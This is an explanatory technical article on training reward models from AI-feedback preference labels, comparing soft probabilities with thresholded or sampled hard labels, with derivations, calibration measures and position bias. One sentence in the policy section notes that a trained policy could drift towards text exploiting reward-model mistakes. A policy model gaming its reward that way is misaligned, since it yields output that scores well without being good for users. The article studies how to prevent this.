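# Soft Probability Targets versus Hard Labels from AI Feedback Models

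## What are soft and hard labels from an AI feedback model?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that another language model, the feedback model, compares the responses.

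People who compare two responses usually record only their choice. A feedback model also provides a measure of confidence because, as a language model, it computes a probability for every possible continuation of its prompt, including each of the two possible verdicts. Developers can train the reward model on that probability, called a soft label, or round it at 0.5 to 0 or 1 (thresholding) to get a hard label.

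*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF at Anthropic and reported, without giving figures, that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. AI feedback has since become a common source of preference data, but it has not replaced human feedback. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that academic work finds AI preference data performs about as well as human data, while the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

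### One comparison, from prompt to label

Constitutional AI is a method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. For harmlessness, humans supply only a short list of written principles, the "constitution". Before any labelling starts, a model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, then criticises and rewrites its answers. The researchers fine-tune a language model on the rewrites, and that model generates the pairs of responses to be compared.

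One of Bai and colleagues' example prompts is a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The fine-tuned model writes two responses. Suppose one declines and explains that the neighbour has a right to privacy, while the other declines and lectures the user about their character. A program draws one principle at random from a list of 16. Several principles ask only for the less harmful response, and one also warns against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The program then assembles a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the principle, the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and the opening of an answer for the feedback model to complete. It puts a few worked examples in the same format before the question. The feedback model is a pretrained language model with no training as a chat assistant.

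The feedback model does not need to write anything. The researchers read off the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) that it assigns to "(A)" and to "(B)" as the next piece of text. Say these are −0.9 and −1.6. They correspond to probabilities of 0.41 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.39 lies on continuations that are neither letter. Normalising removes that remainder:

0.407 / (0.407 + 0.202) = 0.67

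The soft label for this pair is 0.67 in favour of (A), and thresholding would turn it into a hard label of 1. The soft label depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is 0.7 here. Applying the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) to that difference gives σ(0.7) = 0.67.

A middling label like this is probably not unusual. Both responses come from one model that has already learned to avoid the worst answers, so many pairs should be close in quality. The label also depends on which principle was drawn, and with another principle the same pair might have been labelled 0.55 or 0.8. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle made the reward model notably more robust than using a single one throughout, though this is also a qualitative judgement.

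The Constitutional AI researchers produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way, one for each prompt, and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The human comparisons had hard labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the earlier Anthropic paper whose pipeline Constitutional AI reuses, reports that crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but that the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. The main reward model in Constitutional AI therefore learned from both soft labels about harm and hard labels about helpfulness.

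### From labels to scores

A reward model gives each response a single number, while a label concerns a pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests, connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, the probability that A is preferable is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the score gap. A gap of 0 means (A) has a 0.5 probability of being preferred, a gap of 0.7 means 0.67, and a gap of 3 means 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. The score gap is on the same scale as the difference between the feedback model's log-probabilities, so a reward model that exactly reproduced the label in the example would score (A) 0.7 higher than (B).

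Training pushes the reward model's probability towards the label by minimising a cross-entropy loss. Write p for the label and q for σ of the score gap. Then

loss = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

With a hard label of 1, the second term is zero and the loss becomes −log σ(score gap), the form usually used for human choices. With a soft label, both terms remain. If the reward model has a gap of 3 on the wifi pair, q is 0.95. The loss is then 0.05 with the hard label but 1.04 with the soft label, because q is far above that label. If the gap shrank to 0.7, the soft-label loss would fall to 0.64.

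The loss cannot fall below 0.64. Lambert explains why this kind of floor exists when training on soft targets in general: cross-entropy is the target's own entropy (its built-in uncertainty) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from target to prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, the entropy is 0.64, and the other 0.41 of the loss at a gap of 3 is divergence, which training can remove.

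In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study comparing AI and human feedback on summarising and dialogue, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used the same loss on soft labels. They point out that training a reward model on AI labels is a kind of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. On that view, a soft label gives the reward model more of the output to imitate. They chose soft labels over hard ones because a probability conveys more information.

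### From scores to a policy

The reward model is only an intermediate product. The policy comes next, and it learns by writing responses, receiving scores and shifting towards whatever scored well. If nothing else entered the objective, the policy could drift towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to maximise

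average score − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution over responses moves away from the starting model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

Published values of β vary widely. Lee and colleagues used 0.05, in a version of the objective that also multiplies the score by 1 − β. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used 0.001. Since the divergence there typically stayed under 100, the penalty seldom lowered the score by more than 0.1, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. Constitutional AI kept the same hyperparameters, so the penalty can't have done much to restrain its policies either.

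The choice of label matters because the policy responds to the size of the gaps between scores as well as to which score is higher. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving β. Labels that lead the reward model to exaggerate these gaps therefore weaken the penalty, even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

### Calibration and two ways to measure it

The quality of a soft label such as 0.67 depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Bai and colleagues expected their labels to be well calibrated because of the multiple-choice format. They relied on *Language Models (Mostly)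 Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large language models were well calibrated on questions with visible lettered options.

Unlike trivia questions, preference comparisons require someone to decide what counts as correct. A researcher can write pairs in which one response is better by design, or use human raters' choices as the standard. If the raters disagree, a label of 0.67 could mean either that (A) has a two-thirds chance of being the better response or that two thirds of raters would choose it. The Bradley–Terry formula works with either meaning, but a label can be calibrated in one sense and not in the other.

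Two numbers usually summarise calibration, and an invented dataset of 100 labels shows how they work. Each label gives the probability of the response the feedback model favours, so 0.3 for (A) becomes 0.7 for (B). Sixty labels are at 0.7, and 42 of them favour the better response, which is 70 percent and matches the label exactly. The other forty are at 0.9, but only 30 of them, or 75 percent, favour the better response.

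Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the labels into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

ECE = 0.60 × |0.70 − 0.70| + 0.40 × |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.06

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A label of 0.7 costs 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong; a label of 0.9 costs 0.01 or 0.81. Over the hundred labels that gives

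Brier = (42 × 0.09 + 18 × 0.49 + 30 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.21

Lower is better for both measures. After thresholding, every label for the same hundred pairs has a confidence of 1, and 72 of the labels are right.

| Labels | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels of 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| The same labels after thresholding | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0 | 0.25 |

For hard labels, the Brier score and ECE both reduce to the error rate. In this example, the thresholded labels have a worse Brier score than a constant 0.5, although they pick the better response 72 percent of the time and a constant 0.5 expresses no preference. ECE alone is a poor guide because a label that carries no information can be perfectly calibrated, as the last row shows. The Brier score rewards telling good responses from bad as well as giving calibrated probabilities, which is why Kadavath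 and colleagues report it where the two aims diverge. Recent work still uses both measures. For instance, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) applies them to language models that give several answers with a confidence for each.

ECE values from different papers may not be directly comparable. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into groups of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, and the same labels can have different ECE values under the two schemes.

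### Rounded, sampled and parsed verdicts

Papers use "hard label" for at least three things, and they do not carry the same information.

A thresholded probability is a soft label rounded to 0 or 1, so the 0.67 in the example becomes 1. Lee and colleagues round this way when they measure how often their feedback model agrees with people, turning 0.6 and 0.4 into 1 and 0, but they train on the unrounded numbers. Rounding is deterministic, so a hundred pairs with soft labels of 0.67 would all get a label of 1.

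A sampled verdict is one answer that the feedback model generates at random according to its probabilities. For the wifi pair, it would be (A) about two times in three and (B) otherwise. A single verdict is cruder than the soft label, but the average over many is still 0.67, so sampling adds noise without favouring either side. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists averaging repeated queries as one way to obtain a soft score, along with asking the model for a number and reading its log-probabilities. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.) Human choices resemble sampled verdicts more than thresholded ones, because each comes from one rater in a population that might have split.

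A parsed verdict is a choice that a program extracts from text written by the feedback model. The text may be a sentence such as "The first response is better" or a more structured output. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select training pairs for DPO, restricts its GPT-5 judges to a one-field record in which the winner is either 0 or 1. If the model answered immediately and always took the most probable continuation, the verdict matches a thresholded probability. If it sampled, or reasoned at length first, the verdict is closer to a random draw, and the text does not show how likely the opposite verdict was.

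A comparison of soft and hard labels should use hard labels made by rounding the soft labels to 0 or 1. Both then come from the same computation, so any difference in the resulting reward model is due to the rounding. This is also the natural reading of the experiment by Bai and colleagues, who describe their hard labels only as 0s and 1s. Comparing soft labels from one feedback model with verdicts parsed from another model's output would mix the effect of rounding with differences in prompt, sampling and model.

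### Rounding the probability or trusting it

The question, then, is what rounding loses and what trusting the probability risks.

Rounding loses the difference between a near-tie and a clear case. Labels of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, so the reward model trains on them in the same way. *RE-PO* (2025) calls dependence on hard labels a critical limitation of methods such as DPO. Its own soft labels come from an iterative statistical procedure that estimates how much to trust each existing hard label, not from a feedback model's probabilities.

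One risk of soft labels is that the probability can be wrong. In the invented dataset, the labels of 0.9 should have been 0.75, and a reward model that fitted them closely would learn the same overconfidence. Having the feedback model reason in writing before its verdict (chain of thought) can make this much worse by pushing the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues responded by clamping the probabilities, moving any label outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range.

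Rounding does not correct overconfidence, because a label of 1 is the most confident probability possible. If a label of 0.9 should have been 0.75, rounding it to 1 moves it further from the correct value. Rounding can help when labels are underconfident. By the Brier score, replacing labels of 0.67 with 1 is an improvement only if those labels are right more than about 83 percent of the time.

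## What does a reward model learn from each kind of label?

With cross-entropy loss, a soft label trains the reward model toward a finite gap between the two responses' scores. A thresholded label specifies only which response should score higher, and other parts of the training run determine how far the gap grows.

### The target gap

Write d for the score gap. Since 1 − σ(d) equals σ(−d), the loss for a label p is

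loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(−d) is −σ(d). The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is therefore

slope = −p · (1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p) · σ(d) = σ(d) − p

This is the reward model's probability minus the label. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the gap grows while the reward model's probability is below the label and shrinks while it is above. The two are equal when

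d = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the log-odds of the label. The slope rises steadily with d, so there is only one such point and it is the minimum.

| Label | Target gap | Slope at a gap of 0 | Slope at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| 1 (hard) | none | −0.50 | −0.05 |

With a hard label of 1, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap d. A larger gap therefore always lowers the loss, but by less and less.

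Thresholding turns labels of 0.55 and 0.95 into the same hard label, shown in the last row of the table. The original labels stand for odds of 11 to 9 and 19 to 1, and their target gaps differ by a factor of about 15. Thresholding distorts the near-tie much more, because at a gap of 0 the hard label's slope is ten times that of the 0.55 label but only slightly larger than that of the 0.95 label.

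Rounding also makes labels unstable near 0.5. Labels of 0.49 and 0.51 have nearly the same target gaps, −0.04 and 0.04, but they round to 0 and 1. A different constitutional principle or a small change in the question's wording could easily move such a label across 0.5 and reverse the direction of training on that pair.

### Sampled verdicts have the same target

A sampled verdict is also 0 or 1, but unlike a thresholded label, it gives the same slope as the soft label when averaged over many draws. The slope is σ(d) − 1 with probability p and σ(d) with probability 1 − p, so its average is σ(d) − p. The target gap is therefore the same too.

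In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that any two labelling schemes with the same average label for each pair have the same expected loss, because the loss is linear in the label. The result also applies to graded human judgments, such as "slightly better" recorded as 0.75.

Sampling adds noise to the slope. When the gap for a 0.67 pair has reached 0.71, the soft label's slope is zero, so training on the pair changes nothing. A sampled verdict still produces a slope of −0.33 or 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.47. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) describes the same effect in distillation generally. Targets closer to the true probabilities reduce the variance of the student's training, and in the paper's experiments they also raise its final accuracy. Averaging several verdicts per pair is a partial substitute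 for a soft label. Averaging k verdicts divides the variance by k, so ten verdicts bring the standard deviation down to 0.15. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, the variance of the student's predictions falls at the same rate.

Sampling noise averages out only if the reward model sees enough verdicts that bear on the same gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like a preference of 1 in a small sample. If the true preference for response A is 0.8, three sampled verdicts will all favour A about half the time. A reward model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would treat a single sampled verdict exactly as it treats a thresholded label. With one verdict per pair, the noise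 therefore has to average out across similar pairs. With thresholding there may be nothing to average, because similar pairs can all have the same hard label.

### Why thresholded labels leave the scale open

Suppose an ideal feedback model's probabilities follow a true reward r\* through the Bradley–Terry formula. The thresholded label is then 1 exactly when r\*(A) is larger than r\*(B). Because r\* ranks every pair in agreement with its hard label, the data are separable. Any positive multiple c·r\* ranks the pairs the same way, and its hard-label loss on a pair with true reward gap d is log(1 + e^(−c|d|)), which falls towards zero as c grows but never reaches it.

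The table shows this effect on three pairs with soft labels of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.95. It gives the average loss when a reward model's scores are c times the true reward.

| Multiple c | Loss with hard labels | Loss with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.61 |

Soft labels favour the true reward. Hard labels favour whichever multiple is largest, and by that standard the true reward is a poor fit.

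*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion formally. Given unlimited data, noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones. If the person comparing makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart two options are. If the person never makes a mistake, the data reveal only the order of the options, and multiplying the reward by any positive number would leave the comparisons the same. The paper stresses that this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Bradley–Terry form, which the noise in real human judgments may not have.

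The order of the responses doesn't determine the spacing between their scores, or the overall scale. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 0.2 and 3. Scores of 0, 2.8 and 3 would fit the thresholded labels equally well, but they would rate a response that is barely better than the worst as nearly as good as the best, and multiplying all the scores by the same number would not correct this.

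Because the loss has no minimum, what the model learns depends on the training procedure. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show that when linear models are trained by gradient descent without regularisation, the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given size. The weights themselves diverge, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains in its account of the same result. The smallest gaps will often belong to near-ties, so after a very long run on thresholded labels, the model's ranking would depend largely on the verdicts the feedback model was least certain about.

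Convergence is very slow, however. If a single gap could move freely from 0 under a hard label of 1, it would reach d in time d + e^d − 1, in units set by the learning rate. A gap of 3 would take about 22 units, a gap of 6 about 410, and a gap of 10 about 22,000. In practice, therefore, early stopping and any regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, set the scale of the gaps, and neither depends on how confident the feedback model was.

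### What limits the gaps in practice

Reward models are large networks that use the same parameters for all pairs, and developers usually train them for only a few passes over the data (Liu and colleagues use two). With so little training, they mostly learn features that recur across many pairs.

Gaps can stay finite even with thresholded labels if the reward model can't distinguish between pairs that have different labels. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, the only difference the reward model can detect is that response (A) declines politely and response (B) lectures the user. It then has to give all 100 pairs the same reward gap between (A) and (B). Suppose also that the feedback model labels 80 pairs 0.75 and the other 20 pairs 0.35, because of details that the reward model misses. The soft labels average 0.67, so the best gap is 0.71. After thresholding, 80 labels are 1 and 20 are 0,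 so the best gap is log(80/20) = 1.39, about twice as large. If all 100 soft labels had been above 0.5, thresholding would have made them all 1, and there would be no finite optimum.

Thresholding can also reverse a ranking. If 60 of the labels are instead 0.45 and 40 are 0.95, their average is 0.65 and the best gap is 0.62 in favour of (A). Rounding turns these into 60 labels of 0 and 40 of 1, and the best gap becomes −0.41, in favour of (B). The ranking reverses because soft labels give strong preferences more weight than weak ones, and thresholding replaces this weighting with a simple majority.

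Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think reward models trained on 0 and 1 labels usually underfit, because regularisation keeps their scores finite when the optimal scores would be infinite. They consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the policy close to its starting model.

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments suggests that underfitting is not guaranteed. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to assign a probability to every pair in a public preference dataset, then trained smaller reward models on labels derived from those probabilities. Each smaller model trained on 32,768 pairs, and the share of ties (labels of 0.5) varied. With no ties, every label was 0 or 1. Under the sampling rule they describe, a probability above 0.5 could become only 0.5 or 1, so the labels without ties always favoured the response that the large model preferred, as thresholded labels do.

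The researchers then measured cross-entropy against the large model's probabilities on held-out pairs. The smaller model built on Gemma 2 had a loss of 6.48 when trained without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the labels were ties. For the one built on Llama 3.2, the losses were 1.04 and 0.33. Giving every response the same score would produce a loss of 0.69. Yet the Gemma model trained without ties still ranked 93.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 94.7 percent when a quarter were tied. A model can rank this well and still have such a high loss only if its scores for some pairs are extremely far apart. This looks like the separability problem appearing within two epochs, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. Dropping the ties also changed which pairs were in the training set.

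### How the policy responds to the scale

The equivalence between doubling every score and halving β follows from the policy's objective. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where y runs over possible responses and π₀ is the starting model. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to π(y) has to be the same for every response:

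r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The best policy is the starting model with each response reweighted by exp(score/β). The odds of writing (A) rather than (B) therefore change by a factor of exp(d/β), where d is the score of (A) minus the score of (B). Multiplying every score by c changes this factor to exp(c·d/β), the same as dividing β by c.

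When β is 1, a reward model that reproduces a soft label of 0.67 multiplies the odds of (A) over (B) by 2, which are the feedback model's own odds. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the best policy writes (A) twice as often as (B). With a reward gap of 3, which a hard label might have produced by the time training stopped, it writes (A) about 20 times as often. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that with an infinite gap, the best policy never writes (B), whatever the value of β.

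Published values of β are much smaller than 1, so the optimum is extreme with either kind of label. At a β of 0.1, even the soft label's gap of 0.71 changes the odds by a factor of about 1,200. Training runs stop well short of the optimum, so the formula is a poor guide to how far the policy will move, though it reliably shows which way a larger scale pushes it.

The equivalence also complicates experiments that compare soft and hard labels. If researchers train one policy on scores from each kind of label with the same β, the effective strength of the KL penalty probably differs too. Tuning β separately for each reward model, or dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation, would remove a difference in overall scale. Neither adjustment would restore the relative sizes of the gaps, so if soft labels still did better, that would be stronger evidence that their extra information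 matters.

### The statistical case for soft targets

Most of the theory of soft targets comes from work on distillation. In distillation terms, the feedback model is the teacher and the reward model is the student.

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) considers an ideal teacher that reports the true probability of every label. For any fixed student, the average loss over a training set estimates the loss on the whole population. Sampled labels and true probabilities both give unbiased estimates, but the paper proves that using true probabilities never gives a higher variance. The variances are equal only if the labels are certain or the student's loss is the same whichever label comes up.

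For a preference pair, switching the label from 0 to 1 changes the loss by exactly d, the gap between the two rewards. Sampling a hard label with probability p therefore adds a variance of p(1 − p)·d² for each pair, which using p itself as a soft label avoids. At the target gaps, this variance is 0.01 for a soft label of 0.55, 0.11 for 0.67 and 0.41 for 0.95. Near-ties contribute little because a wrong verdict has little effect on the loss when the gap is small.

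Menon and colleagues test the ideal case, where the true probabilities are known, using synthetic data. They train a linear classifier on between 5 and 500 examples, repeating each size 100 times. Training on true probabilities gives clearly better accuracy than training on sampled labels when there are few examples, and the advantage narrows as the training set grows. This is consistent with the benefit coming from lower variance, since more data also reduces variance.

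*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that a lower-variance estimate of the loss doesn't in itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. Menon and colleagues give a bound that links the two, but it requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is bounded only if something, such as regularisation, limits the scores.

Liu and colleagues extend the argument to reward models. They assume that the average label for each pair equals the true preference probability, the share of the whole population that would prefer (A). Under that assumption, they prove that finer-grained labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a reward model might do on new pairs than on its training pairs. This makes better performance more plausible but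 doesn't guarantee it.

Their main experiment compares four kinds of label, all derived from the large reward model's probabilities, with five training runs for each. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, differs from the training data.

| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
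|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Sampled 0 or 1 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

On held-out pairs, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, reward models trained on soft labels score about five points higher than those trained on sampled labels, a gap much larger than that variation.

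The hard labels in this comparison were sampled, so the result does not show that soft labels beat thresholded ones. At a probability of 0.67, sampling picks the less preferred response a third of the time, which thresholding never does. The three-level labels never do this either, and they recover most of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues also made the probabilities much less extreme by dividing the log-odds by 6.7, so that the most common values fell between 0.6 and 0.7. The original probabilities were heavily concentrated near 1, and they thought real preferences would be more varied. With the original probabilities, sampling would have flipped far fewer labels, and the advantage of soft labels would presumably have been smaller.

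### When the feedback model is wrong

All of these results hold only if the soft labels are right on average. Menon and colleagues also derive a bound for an imperfect teacher. It has a variance term that shrinks as the number of examples grows, and a second term that depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones and does not change with the number of examples.

With enough unbiased human labels, their average estimates a preference more accurately than a biased feedback model does. Suppose the true preference for some type of pair is 0.67 and the feedback model always reports 0.80. Its squared error is 0.017, however many pairs it labels. If human raters give unbiased hard labels, the average of n labels has an expected squared error of 0.22/n, which is lower than the feedback model's error once n exceeds 13.

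Hard labels from the feedback model don't remove the bias. Labels sampled from its probabilities average 0.80, so they have the same bias as the soft labels and more noise, as Liu and colleagues point out for distillation in general. If its probabilities are thresholded instead, every label is 1.

A more realistic bias would favour some property of the responses, such as length. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer response. If that response is slightly worse, with a true gap of −0.3, the measured gap is 0.2. Its soft label rises from 0.43 to 0.55, while its hard label changes from 0 to 1. If the true gap is 2.9, the soft label rises from 0.95 to 0.97 and the hard label stays at 1. Thresholding therefore removes this kind of bias from clear cases but magnifies it in close ones.

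Menon and colleagues come close to testing thresholding itself. On synthetic data, they distort the true probabilities by varying amounts without moving any across 0.5, so the teacher's accuracy stays constant. At one extreme, probabilities of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.95 become 0.87, 0.94 and 0.99, most of the way to the 1 that rounding would give. At the other, 0.67 becomes almost exactly 0.5 and 0.95 becomes 0.72. The student is most accurate with undistorted probabilities and gets worse in both directions. Rounding would give the same hard labels at every level of distortion, so soft labels pushed close enough to 0.5 could be worse than rounded ones, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

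A more accurate teacher does not always have better probabilities. In an image-classification experiment, Menon and colleagues trained teacher networks with between 8 and 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The teachers' accuracy rose with depth, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. By analogy, replacing a feedback model with a stronger one could improve the hard labels but make the soft labels worse. Whether it does depends on the feedback model's calibration, which researchers have to measure.

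Recent evidence on language models' probabilities is mixed, which fits this theory. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three language models to state probabilities for the categories of social-science texts, then rounded the same outputs to get hard labels. This is the right comparison for thresholding, although the labels were outcomes in a regression, not training targets for a reward model. Wang and Li compared the estimated coefficients with those from human labels. Soft labels used directly had lower error in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and with Qwen3-32B they did worse than hard labels on all three datasets.

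When Wang and Li used a small sample of human labels to correct the estimates, soft labels had 0.6 to 21 percent lower error than hard labels in all nine combinations, under both correction methods. Training a reward model directly on a feedback model's probabilities resembles the uncorrected case, because no human labels are available to remove the bias.

The benefit of soft labels also depends on the probabilities containing information that the verdicts don't. When Wang and Li simulated soft labels that were only a recoding of the hard ones, both kinds gave identical results under the correction method that fits a linear model to the labels. Similarly, if a feedback model reported 0.9 for every response it preferred, its soft labels would still give the reward model a finite target gap, but they could not distinguish a near-tie from a clear case.

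## How are probabilities read from a feedback model, and are they calibrated?

The quality of soft labels depends on the probabilities behind them, which depend partly on how developers obtain them. Developers commonly use the probabilities of the option tokens, a percentage that the model writes out, the share of repeated verdicts that favour each response, or the output of a separately trained layer. The same feedback model can give quite different labels for the same pair depending on the method.

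### Four readouts and their costs

The wifi example used option-token probabilities, which are the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two tokens that label the responses. Bai and colleagues used letters as labels, while Lee and colleagues used "1" and "2". This method takes little compute because the feedback model processes the prompt once and generates no text. Kadavath and colleagues consider showing the model the options before it chooses crucial. Otherwise, the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and a longer phrase that names him.

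This readout requires access to log-probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but users of a commercial model get only what the provider's interface returns. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, obtained them for OpenAI's closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano. Newer models may not offer the same access, because providers can change what they expose with each release. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may also omit the less probable option, and then the developer can't compute the label exactly.

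A feedback model can state a probability through any text interface. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, ask the model to write a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that response B is better. This requires generating a few tokens, and occasionally a program can't parse the output. The written number also need not match the probabilities the model assigns to the option tokens. For example, a model could write 0.7 but put 0.99 of its probability on one letter when asked for a verdict.

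A developer can also estimate a probability without log-probabilities by asking the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and taking the share of answers that give a particular verdict. For a probability of 0.67, going from 10 verdicts to 30 reduces the standard deviation of the share from 0.15 to 0.09. The share also depends on the sampling temperature. Tian and colleagues take 10 verdicts at a temperature of 0.7. This temperature divides the log-odds of a one-token verdict by 0.7, so a probability of 0.67 produces an average share of 0.73. At a temperature of 0, all 10 verdicts would normally be the same, and the share would be a hard label that took ten queries instead of one.

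If the model reasons before each verdict, repeated sampling captures variation between lines of reasoning that a single readout would miss. In one test, Bai and colleagues averaged the option-token probabilities from five samples of reasoning, which raised accuracy slightly.

A trained output head is an extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the head on one hard label per answer, as a convenient approximation to a soft label. The head was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated elsewhere. Its Brier score was 0.15 on trivia but 0.43 on a story-completion task, where always predicting 0.5 would have scored a better 0.25. Adding the other tasks to the training data lowered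 the story-completion score to 0.11.

Training a head can take little compute if labels are available. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 210-million-parameter text classifier on about a million labels from a larger language model. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and the classifier needs about 200 milliseconds per item on a laptop processor. It checks answers against a reference answer, which is easier than comparing two open-ended responses. A head trained on preference pairs would largely duplicate the reward model's job, so it is most useful when a developer has a modest number of trusted labels and wants to use them to label many more pairs.

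| Readout | Cost per pair | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Option-token probabilities | One pass over the prompt | Log-probabilities |
| Stated percentage | One short written answer | Text only |
| Share of repeated verdicts | One written answer per verdict, often 10 to 30 | Text only |
| Trained output head | One pass, after training on labelled examples | The model's internals, or a separate classifier |

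### Position bias

All of these readouts can depend on which response the prompt shows first. Lee and colleagues measured this position bias in 2023 with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They asked each model to compare pairs of summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. After the swap, the largest model chose the same position, and therefore the other summary, in 18 percent of pairs, the middle one in 21 percent and the smallest in 56 percent.

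The direction of the bias also varied between models. When the largest model stuck to one position, it chose the first response 94 percent of the time. The two smaller models chose the second in 91 and 99 percent of such cases. A correction designed for one feedback model could therefore worsen the bias in another.

These models are now old, but small models released later had the same problem. Li and colleagues found that when the two responses in a pair switched order, Gemma-2-9B's option-token verdict stayed the same in 80 percent of pairs, and Qwen-2.5-7B's in 65 percent. When Qwen stated a probability without reasoning first, its verdict stayed the same in only 50 percent of pairs.

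Lee and colleagues' remedy is to query the model with the responses in both orders and average the two probabilities for the same response. Suppose the feedback model gives a response 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, a mild preference. Thresholding that average at 0.5 gives a hard label of 1, whereas thresholding each probability first gives 1 and 0, which average to a tie. A developer who wants hard labels should therefore average first, because thresholding first discards the fact that 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.4 is.

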